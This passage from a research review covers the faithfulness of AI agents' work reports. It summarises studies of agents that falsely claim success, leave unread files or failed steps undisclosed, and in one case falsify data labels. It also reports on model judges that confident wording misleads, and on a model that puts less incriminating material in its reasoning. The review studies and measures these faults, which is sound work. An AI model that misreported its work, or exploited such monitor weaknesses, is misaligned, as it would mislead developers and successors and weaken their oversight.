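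Pull requests provide some evidence from real projects. An agent that opens one writes a description of its changes for reviewers. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) automatically compared these descriptions with the code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their formula scored whether the description's length suited the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. Only 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored low enough to count as highly inconsistent.

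This is far below the 37.24% for work reports, but the method is much cruder. The formula doesn't check whether the code does what the description promises. Two of the researchers also went through a test sample of 600 by hand, and the formula caught only 55% of the mismatches they found of the kind it was designed to detect.

The researchers then read and classified 432 descriptions that partly or wholly failed to match the code. The agent claimed changes it had not made in 45.4% of them and left out significant changes in 22.0%, while 18.8% consisted of placeholder or generic text. False claims were about twice as common as omissions, whereas in clinical notes omissions are more common.

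That comparison depends heavily on the sample. The formula picked out many of the 432 descriptions, so the proportions partly reflect which faults it detects best. The proportions also varied between agents. Claims of changes that didn't exist made up 74.0% of the mismatches for GitHub Copilot, while omissions made up 52.8% for Cursor. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of Copilot's descriptions may have announced work it had not yet started.

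Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests. Maintainers accepted eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates were about 62% and 82%. The remaining gap may exist because reviewers distrust poor descriptions, or because agents write poor descriptions when the code is also poor.

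*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports more favourable results, finding that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their code changes. But a similarity score can stay high when a description omits one important change. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends that agents describe the whole set of changes instead of stringing together the individual commit messages.

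Even a description that covers every change may be a poor handoff note, because it can still leave out skipped tests and abandoned fixes.

### Gaps that agents leave unmentioned

Controlled tests can measure this kind of omission because the researchers know what the agent did and what it should have reported. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers used the log to check which files each agent had read, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

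Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In 27.5%, it neither made that claim nor disclosed the gap, and in 19.6%, it admitted that the review was incomplete. For four of the models, it matters whether undisclosed gaps are counted along with false claims.

| Share of incomplete reviews | False claim of full review | Gap not disclosed | Total misleading |
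|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |

Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 wrote misleading reports about equally often. Counting only false claims would have put their rates at 74% and 10% respectively, making Grok-4.6 look far more reliable. It would also have ranked GPT-5.6-terra ahead of Claude Opus 5, which was less likely to mislead the reader.

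The gaps mattered because the researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that read something from every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that did not mention a gap missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the remaining files.

These rates don't carry over to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks and deliberately made them demanding, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Another Claude model judged whether each report disclosed the gap.

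Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) studied what agents disclose in longer programming work. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents make five to 15 successive large changes to one program, and hidden tests check each one. In 52% of the steps that failed, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. In 26%, it named specific gaps. In another 19%, it stopped without writing a final report, which leaves a successor with only the code and the log.

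Claude Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while the other seven models did so in at most 37%. An agent can't report a fault it never discovered, so an unmentioned gap is an omission only if the record contained evidence of it. Zeng and colleagues found such evidence in many failures. In one, the agent's own checking tool had flagged 11 faulty pieces of code, but the agent decided they were acceptable. The researchers don't say how often agents mentioned such warnings in their final reports.

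Parikh compared agents' final messages with their command logs in small repositories. He counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the other set-ups never did. The published total combines false claims (the first fault) with omissions (the other two). With so few runs, the differences between agents are uncertain.

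An experiment by Huang and colleagues is the closest parallel to a pending blood culture. They gave models the log of an agent that had run one database query and then a broader one. The system had accepted the broader query, but its results never came back. The user then asked a question that only those results could answer. According to *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026), GPT-5.5 flagged the missing data in none of 200 reports. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the instructions made no difference, although it helped substantially in most of the other situations Huang's team tested.

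In a follow-up experiment, Rocchia had the model fill in a structured record alongside its written answer, with a field where it had to list open items or declare that there were none. The record matched the written answer, as the paper's title indicates. A fixed field for open items, like those in some clinical templates, may therefore help little when the model filling it in has already overlooked an item in its written answer. Software that copied unfinished queries from the log wouldn't depend on the model to identify them.

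Researchers could measure omissions in real sessions much as clinical studies measure recall. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a study plan with no results yet, proposes to do this for outside libraries. It would list every library an agent adds to a program and calculate the share the agent names in its response, with and without an instruction to list them all. The logs in SWE-chat would allow a similar count for failed commands. A program could find each failed command, and a reader could check whether the agent had mentioned those that still mattered.

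## Agents' claims of success tested against the true state of the system

A session log isn't always enough to tell whether an agent's report is true, so Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of their disputed claims. In the case of the misdirected merge, the developer discovered the error only by looking at the pull request.

A benchmark with a checkable end state removes much of this doubt. Its designers build a small artificial system, such as an airline's booking database, and specify how the data should look after each task. When the agent stops, a program compares the data with that specification. If the agent has told a customer that it changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change, the claim is false. Because the program grades every run, researchers can count both the false claims that no user noticed and the runs that went well.

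*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used two such benchmarks to study false success, in which an agent says a task is complete when the system's state shows it is not.

### Closing messages in customer service

In tau2-bench, a language model plays a customer, and an agent answers questions and changes records for an airline, a shop or a telecom company. Advani took 9,876 runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, produced by eight models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The final state was wrong in 1,730 of the runs.

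A program then sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of success. "I cannot", "unable to process" and an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as admissions of failure. A run was a false success if the message contained a success phrase and no admission, and an honest failure if it contained an admission and no success phrase. Runs whose last message had both or neither were ambiguous.

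| | All runs | Failed runs | False success (share of failures) | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

To check the labels, Advani had 200 of the failed runs classified by hand, 100 from each of the two clear categories. The human labels matched the program's in 91.5% of cases (kappa 0.86).

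Some of these false successes may contain no false statement. Suppose a customer asks for two changes to a booking, and the agent makes one and reports that the flight "has been updated". The report is true, but the program labels it a false success because the final state is wrong and the message contains a success phrase. In the terms used for clinical notes, the agent has omitted an open item but misreported nothing. The human annotators saw the full logs, but their task was to classify how the agent closed the conversation, not to verify each action it mentioned. It is therefore unclear how many cases are like this.

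An agent's failure also counts as "honest" if the agent says only that it is transferring the customer to a human, even if it doesn't mention what it tried or what the customer still needs. The benchmark therefore tests only the claim that the task is complete, not whether the next person could take over.

Agents can also reach the correct end state while breaking procedural rules, for example by skipping a required policy check. In a study Advani cites, Cao and colleagues found such violations in 27% to 78% of the runs graded as successful on an earlier version of the benchmark.

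The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 30% to 35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that in its failed runs it tended to use that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking the database.

### Why telecom may differ

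Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, but in telecom the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. A customer who can see that the phone still has no signal will probably say so, which makes it hard for the agent to claim success.

That explanation is plausible but untested, because telecom is the only domain of this kind in the data and it differs from the others in several ways. Its tasks involve troubleshooting more than bookings and refunds, which the success phrases seem to suit better. A false claim such as "your data should work now" might match no phrase and be counted as ambiguous. Such misclassification can't explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the rate would be about 21%, less than half the rate for airline or retail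 tasks.

If the customer's access to the system is the cause, agents may report more reliably when someone else can see the result before the work ends. Many coding sessions are more like the airline tasks, because the developer may not run the program until after reading the report.

### A status field instead of a message

In AppWorld, agents write code to do errands in simulated apps, such as ordering goods or paying a friend. When an agent finishes, it records either "success" or "fail" in a database, so no one has to interpret its wording. Tests then check whether the apps' data changed correctly. Advani found 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded a status. In 1,425 of them (75.8%), the status was "success".

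This figure comes from a small part of the published data. Advani had 8,190 runs but excluded all those by two of the four agent designs, because these agents recorded either "success" or nothing, so the field gave no information about how the work had gone.

Advani also excluded runs that stopped without recording a status. The two remaining designs produced 1,042 of these. If they count as failures, false success drops from 75.8% of failures to about 49%. Excluding them makes sense in a study of false claims, but they also cause problems for a successor, who inherits an abandoned task with no report.

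The models tested were also old. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder all date from 2023 or 2024, and they failed most of these tasks. The 75.8% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often current agents falsely claim success, though it is good evidence that false success occurs outside customer service and does not depend on how a program reads a closing message.

In the logs, agents that falsely claimed success had typically taken many steps that read data, such as listing payments repeatedly, and none that changed anything. Agents that admitted failure had more often attempted the same change several times. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, so many seem to have stopped too early. On the hardest tasks, they made more calls than those that admitted failure, 51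 compared with 34.

### How often a claim of success is false

A successor who reads "done" doesn't know whether the task failed, so the share of failures that agents misreport is not the figure they need. They need the share of success claims that are false. Advani doesn't report it, but simple arithmetic on the tau2-bench counts gives an estimate:

616 false successes ÷ 1,730 failures = 35.6%

616 false successes ÷ 9,876 runs = 6.2%

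616 false successes ÷ (616 + 8,146 successful runs) = 7.0%

The share in the last line is based on counting every successful run as ending with a claim of success, so it is higher if some didn't. It also leaves out the 361 ambiguous failures. If all of those contained a success claim, the share would be 10.7%.

The telecom runs lower the average. By the same calculation, between 11% and 12% of success claims were false in airline and retail tasks, compared with about 0.4% in telecom, which supplied 41% of the runs.

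On AppWorld, agents in the two designs that Advani kept recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those records (71%) were false. That rate is ten times the one on tau2-bench, although the share of failures that agents reported as successes only roughly doubled, from 35.6% to 75.8%. Most of the difference arises because the agents failed more often on AppWorld. The newer models tested on tau2-bench completed 82% of the tasks, while the older models tested on AppWorld completed about 24% of the runs that ended with a recorded status.

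The same effect can reverse a comparison between two agents. In an invented example, one agent fails 5 tasks in 100 and claims success in 4 of those failures, so 4 of its 99 success claims are false (4%). Another fails 30 in 100 and claims success in 6 of those failures, so 6 of its 76 success claims are false (8%). The second agent admits most of its failures, but a successor has more reason to doubt its reports of success.

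These rates are not comparable with the 37% of real coding reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim, because that 37% includes reports with only one wrong detail, even if the task had succeeded.

### Model judges and confident language

Most systems have no stored answer to compare with the final state, so developers often ask another language model to judge from the log whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 295 tau2-bench runs.

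The scores are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank the pairs the wrong way round. Suppose a detector scores three false successes at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two true successes at 0.5 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

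No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions. GPT-4o scored 0.488 when it read the whole log. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest score, 0.640, when Advani removed the agent's closing message, compared with 0.576 when the message was included. Four of the five judges did better without the message, even though it contains the claim they had to assess.

Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, raised Sonnet's score on complete logs only from 0.576 to 0.632 and left Llama 3.3's almost unchanged.

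Among runs that ended in the wrong state, the judges consistently rated those in which the agent claimed success as more complete than those in which it admitted failure. An accurate judge would have rated them equally incomplete. This suggests that the judges, like ROUGE in the New York study of handoff notes, gave higher scores for wording that didn't reflect what mattered. A monitor built this way would mostly flag agents that had already admitted failure.

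The judges did no better on AppWorld, where they saw a list of the agent's calls and no closing message. GPT-4o's best score was 0.537, achieved when its instructions explained that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change. Advani concludes that a long and varied list of actions misled the judges here.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models might do better. Advani's results don't include any judge from 2026.

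### A classifier that counts words

A much simpler classifier did better. It counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, gives more weight to those uncommon across runs, and learns from labelled examples which are associated with false success. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The simple classifier takes about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor, while a model judge takes about four seconds.

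If reviewers check the tenth of runs that the classifier rates most suspicious, they find 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs they check are false successes. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, they would read 100 logs, find 50 false successes and miss 20. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs a person should check, not to replace the check.

Advani also reports that the best judge found only 13% of false successes at the same review rate, and concludes that the classifier recovers four to eight times as many. This exaggerates the gap because the test sets were different. The published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of the runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC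 is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still scores higher, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of its training data. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. A linear version recovered to 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain. Training on runs by 2024 models and testing on runs by the newer models gave an AUROC of 0.73.

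### Whether the classifier learned its own labels

One objection to the tau2-bench result is that the classifier might have learned to spot the phrases used to label the runs. A program labelled runs as false successes because their closing messages contained certain phrases, and the classifier then learned from those messages. A true success needed only a correct end state, so its closing message could use any wording. Consistent with this objection, "has been" and "successfully" were among the classifier's most useful features.

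Advani reports three controls. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases lowered the classifier's AUROC by only 0.001. Training the classifier on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. The classifier reached 0.95 on AppWorld, where the labels come from a status field and the classifier is given only the agent's calls.

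These controls address only part of the objection. Advani tested the removal of phrases on a random split of the runs, in which the same tasks appear in both training and test data. The scores without the closing message probably come from the same kind of split, since they are so close to the random-split results. A classifier can do well on such a split by recognising tasks that agents often fail, without learning anything about false reports. Advani reports neither control for the unseen tasks on which the AUROC was 0.83.

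The AppWorld result concerns separating false claims of success from honest reports of failure, which a monitor could already do by reading the status field. Separating false claims of success from true ones is harder, and the AppWorld test did not measure this because it included no true successes.

A stronger control would compare false successes only with true successes whose messages contain the same success phrases. Without that comparison, 0.83 may overstate how well the classifier can tell a false "your refund has been processed" from a true one. The counts of false successes don't depend on the classifier, so this objection doesn't affect them.

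### Checking each claim against the log

FaithDetector, the tool that Yang and colleagues built for coding agents, checks a complete work report claim by claim against the log up to that point. It picks out the statements that the log could confirm or refute, looks for the relevant records, and labels each statement faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. The kinds of error the researchers had found in real sessions guide the search. For a claim that work is complete, for example, the tool checks whether the evidence covers everything the user asked for.

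The tool runs on GPT-6 Astra. Yang and colleagues compared it with the same model asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both had access to the whole log but not to what the developer said afterwards. They tested both on the hand-labelled claims from their random sample of real sessions.

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
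| Warnings that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 for faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 (average of the two F1 scores) | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The macro-F1 scores understate the difference between the two methods, because most claims were faithful and both methods classified those well. Of the roughly 480 unfaithful claims in the sample, FaithDetector missed about 60 and the plain question missed about 190.

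One report described an entity list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the reader moves down the page, but the saved code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught this error, which the plain question missed. FaithDetector was too strict in another case, where an agent said that installing a package had created a certain file. The installation normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked that the file was there.

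The scores could be too favourable. The same team designed the tool, defined the errors and wrote the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that their annotations may share mistakes with the detector. They also excluded claims that couldn't be confirmed or refuted from the log, which a detector would encounter in everyday use. FaithDetector had both a guide to common errors and a set format for its answers, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

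Like other tools that check claims, FaithDetector can't detect omissions. Yang and colleagues also warn that training agents to satisfy such a detector might teach them to evade it.

### Why the two results are compatible

Advani's judges failed and GPT-6 Astra did well, but they had different tasks. The judges had to decide whether an entire task had succeeded, which depends on the company's rules and on every change the customer needed. FaithDetector only has to decide whether the log supports a particular sentence. A log can fully support an agent's statement that it issued a refund without showing that the rules forbade the refund.

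GPT-6 Astra is also much more capable than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it found three in five unfaithful claims even when asked the plain question. The data differed too, because a coding log often contains the edited files and test output that contradict a false claim. AUROC and F1 scores aren't on a common scale. Running GPT-6 Astra on Advani's conversations, or the older judges on the coding reports, would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

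### Developers' own tests of honest reporting

Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish some of the results in a system card, a document about the model's capabilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two results directly relevant to work reports, both from the company's measurements of its own products.

In the first test, called Coding Deception, models do programming tasks, and OpenAI counts final responses that misrepresent the work, including false reports of completed actions, checks, tool access and work still running in the background. With both models set to reason as long as they could, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was four times GPT-6 Astra's. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly eight times that of GPT-6 Sol, a later and less capable model than Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and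 says the rates don't apply to ordinary use. It is also hard to tell from a ratio alone how often reports are false, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% would both be fourfold.

The second test gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 77.8% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%, so Astra is much better at reporting a simple and important kind of open item, a step that it could not carry out. The size of the gain seems sensitive to small changes in the test, because OpenAI's first description of the test gave only a tenfold difference between the two models, while these later figures imply almost fiftyfold. When Astra worked under a simulated time limit, its failure rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%.

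OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to discourage such behaviour, so customers may see lower rates.

A third exercise used more realistic work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model continue from the same point, with another model simulating the results of its commands. A monitoring model then looked for misbehaviour and raised a minor flag in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives overclaiming success and overstating confidence as typical minor cases, but the percentages also include other behaviour, such as ignoring instructions, so they do not measure how often the models reported their work falsely. However, OpenAI says that flags for deception and concealed uncertainty both fell.

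The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, which may make Astra's results look better than they should, because OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that suspects a test may report its work more carefully.

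Apollo Research, an outside group, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction. Apollo saw signs that Astra suspected it was being tested in up to half of its runs, and doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence of good behaviour.

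### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has also tried to get a second, more honest account from the model. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which OpenAI tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including unstated ones, judges whether the answer met each one, and adds anything it was unsure about.

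During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, and admitting a fault never lowers the model's reward. An ordinary reward combines correctness, helpfulness and style, so a confident false report can score higher than a frank admission. With a separate reward for the confession, the model can be rewarded for the false report and again for confessing to it.

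In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number in brackets after each sentence, as if it had counted the words. The first sentence has 11 words but is labeled "(12)". The model wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

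In a more direct test, the researchers trained the model with a deliberately weak scorer that it could fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the scorer, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks an honest account is easier to produce than an invented one that holds together. That may not always be true, since confident language easily misled Advani's judges.

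OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. A confession also assesses whether an answer followed instructions, rather than describing the state of unfinished work as a handoff note does. Its list of uncertainties is the part most like a list of open items, but it would help a successor only if the system requested the confession and passed it on.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its mistake. Training for honesty can't fix that kind of error. An agent that pushed its merge to the wrong repository without detecting the error would leave it out of its confession too, so someone would still have to check the pull request.

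## Whether a successor can resume the work from the note

To test whether a work report helps the agent or person who takes over, researchers can stop a task partway, give successors different accounts of it and compare how well they continue. KC and Budathoki did this with coding agents. A detector can show that a sentence in a report is false, but not whether the report helped the successor.

### Seventy-five interrupted tasks

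KC and Budathoki took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. The tasks came from two difficulty levels covering jobs of 15 minutes to four hours. A predecessor agent, running on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, started each task. They froze its code at up to three moments: after its first change to the program, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. The first two moments occurred in all 75 tasks and the third in 31, which gave 181 handoff points.

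At each handoff point, a successor received the original bug report and the frozen code. In one version of the experiment it received nothing else. The other three versions each added one account of the predecessor's work: its trajectory, a free-form summary or a structured note. Three open models of 24 to 31 billion parameters (Qwen again, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's Devstral Small 2) took the successor's role in turn, for a total of 2,172 runs. Because the code at each handoff point was the same in every version, a consistent difference between versions must come from the account of the work.

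After the interruption, the same model as the predecessor wrote both kinds of note from the log, except that a script filled half of the structured note's fields.

| Filled by | Fields in the structured note |
|---|---|
| Script | State of changes in the repository; changed source files; other files left behind; test outcome after the latest change; latest test command; evidence from the latest test; whether the work still needs completing |
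| Model | Understanding of the problem; work completed; evidence observed; failures and error messages; remaining uncertainty; changes that may need undoing; recommended next action |

The script's last field may have given the structured notes an unfair advantage. In KC and Budathoki's printed example, that field labels the work "unresolved; needs completion". They use the same wording to sort the frozen code by whether it passes the official tests, which a real predecessor could not have run. They say the script uses only logs, the frozen code and data saved with it, but they don't explain how the script sets the label.

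Every successor was also warned to treat the predecessor's account as history, not established fact, and to check important claims against the code.

### Less rediscovery, few extra solutions

A successor without an account of the earlier work has to figure out what the predecessor changed, what it tested and why. KC and Budathoki call this extra work "handoff debt". They measure it mainly in events, where each model action and each tool result counts as one event.

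| Successor received the code and | Qwen: solved | Qwen: median events | Gemma: solved | Gemma: median events | Devstral: solved | Devstral: median events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 46.4% | 99 | 42.5% | 49 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Trajectory | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 21 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Free summary | 51.4% | 53 | 44.2% | 33 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 43.6% | 39 | 44.8% | 125 |

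The trajectory cut the median number of events by 57% to 59%, and the notes cut it by 20% to 46%. Successors also had 42% to 63% less total text to process.

These percentages come from comparing the median of one group of runs with the median of another. KC and Budathoki also paired runs from the same handoff point and calculated the saving within each pair, which gave smaller figures. For structured notes, the 95% confidence intervals were 24% to 34% for Qwen, 17% to 28% for Devstral and 1% to 18% for Gemma. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if all 181 handoff points were independent, although up to three came from the same task.

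The direction of the result is well supported. It held when Qwen repeated 40 of the takeovers three times each. It also held with Gemma and Devstral as predecessors. The trajectory reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings of predecessor and successor. But the savings don't account for writing the notes, and KC and Budathoki did not compare how long the runs took.

The gains in solved tasks were smaller. Notes produced a statistically significant gain only for Devstral, of 9.4 percentage points with summaries and 10.5 with structured notes. The trajectory produced a significant gain for all three successors, but KC and Budathoki did not correct for making nine such comparisons. Under a strict correction, the trajectory's gains for Qwen and Gemma (p = 0.035 and 0.029) would not be significant.

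Much of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the predecessor's code already passed the official tests, and the successor only had to recognise this and avoid breaking it. With the code alone, Devstral ended with failing code at 14 of those 61 points. With a summary, it did so at one. The published rates imply that Devstral solved 17 more tasks with summaries than without, and that 13 of the 17 came from this group. Only three came from the 110 points where the work was incomplete. (The last came from ten points where the predecessor had broken something that used to work.)

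The 110 incomplete points are the closest to an ordinary handoff, and notes helped less there.

| Share solved at the 110 incomplete points | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 23.6% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| Trajectory | 27.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Free summary | 28.2% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Structured note | 26.4% | 16.4% | 20.9% |

With the format that suited it best, each successor solved between 23.6% and 28.2% of the tasks, up from between 13.6% and 23.6%. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none, but only by one or two tasks. More than 70% of the incomplete tasks stayed unsolved whatever the successor received, probably because these small models could not have fixed many of the bugs at all. The experiment can't show whether a stronger successor might gain less from a note because it can reconstruct the history more easily, or more because it can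 act on what the note contains.

KC and Budathoki also did not check the notes for errors or omissions, so they can show that having a note saves work, but not how much harm a false or missing statement does.

### Structured notes against free summaries

Structured notes did not clearly beat free-form summaries. Out of 181 takeovers, successors solved 93 with summaries and 92 with structured notes (Qwen), 80 and 79 (Gemma), and 79 and 81 (Devstral). Summaries led to slightly fewer events with all three models.

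The better format may depend on when the interruption comes. All three successors solved more tasks with summaries when the predecessor was interrupted after making its first change but before testing it, and more with structured notes when it was interrupted after the first test result. A plausible reason is that several fields in the structured note are for test commands and results, so they would be mostly empty before a test has run. But the differences were only one to six tasks out of 75, so the pattern could be chance.

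The most useful format varied by task. In one task from Sphinx, a program for writing documentation, only the successor with the structured note succeeded. Its note identified the bug, the relevant test and the predecessor's doubts about its partial fix. In another Sphinx task, only the successor with the trajectory succeeded. In a task from the testing tool pytest, successors with the trajectory or the summary succeeded, but the one with the structured note failed. KC and Budathoki attribute that failure to the note's unclear record of the state of the tests.

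The trajectory often produced the best results, but it is long. The successor's first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with the trajectory, about 10,000 with either kind of note, and 7,200 with the code alone. A longer first prompt can still reduce total token use if it saves enough later exploration. Devstral processed a median of 1.66 million tokens per run with the trajectory and 2.30 million with either note. Qwen, however, used more tokens with the trajectory, 811,000 compared with 602,000 for summaries.

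KC and Budathoki interrupted their agents early, often after a single change to the program. Even so, the longest first prompt that included a trajectory had 471,000 characters. A day of work would produce a much longer log, and a note would have to cover far more than the notes in this experiment did.

### Why failed attempts matter most

The code a successor inherits shows the predecessor's latest attempt, but usually not earlier attempts that the predecessor undid. Suppose the agent fixing the input value first tried removing all spaces from it. That made the failing test pass but broke the handling of people's full names, so the agent undid the change and tried something else. A successor that sees only the code may well make the same change, run the tests and undo it again. If it runs only the test that was failing, it may report success and leave the names broken.

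A failed test can also be the reason for an odd-looking line of code, and a successor that never saw the result might remove that line as a mistake. A useful note therefore records what the predecessor tried, the command that tested it and how it failed.

The results fit this explanation. Successors with only the code needed the most events when they took over after a failed test and a first attempt to respond to it, with medians of 122 for Qwen, 63 for Gemma and 191 for Devstral. Having the trajectory also increased the share of tasks solved most at this point for Qwen (from 35.5% to 48.4%) and Devstral (from 19.4% to 38.7%). Gemma gained no more from the trajectory at this point than at others, and it solved fewer tasks with a summary than with the code alone.

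Only 31 tasks reached that point, and they were probably harder than the rest, because the predecessor had already failed a test on each of them. Their difficulty could explain why successors needed more events, but not why an account of the work helped them. A direct test would give some successors the full note and others the same note with only the failed attempts removed. KC and Budathoki did not run this test, but when they read unsuccessful takeovers, they found notes that described the work in general terms and left out an exact test command or a warning the successor needed.

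They also found successors that trusted the predecessor's interpretation too much and followed it into a dead end. A record of failed attempts can also mislead. If the predecessor abandoned a good idea because of a typo, a note that says only "tried this, didn't work" may stop the successor from trying it properly. The exact command and error message would let the successor judge whether the idea was at fault.

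### Finding evidence and continuing from it

KC and Budathoki scored whether the successor fixed the bug. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested two narrower abilities, finding the relevant evidence and respecting what the predecessor had already decided or done. They gave six receiving models the same histories, recorded from GPT-5 agents and cut at the same points. Each model worked once from the most recent part of the history, in its original wording, and once from a "structured state", in which GPT-4.1 had organised the relevant facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work. The two versions had the same number of tokens for each task.

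In the 300 evidence tasks, the model read a bug report and the account and had to name the files and lines of code relevant to the bug. Li and colleagues used the F1 score to compare its answer with lines that annotators had marked. The 739 continuation tasks were artificial. In some, a customer had changed one detail of a plan, and the model had to report the new state without losing the earlier decisions. In others, it handled an order that another agent had already partly completed. In the rest, it kept a progress report on a coding task up to date. Each task had between 8 and 17 requirements.

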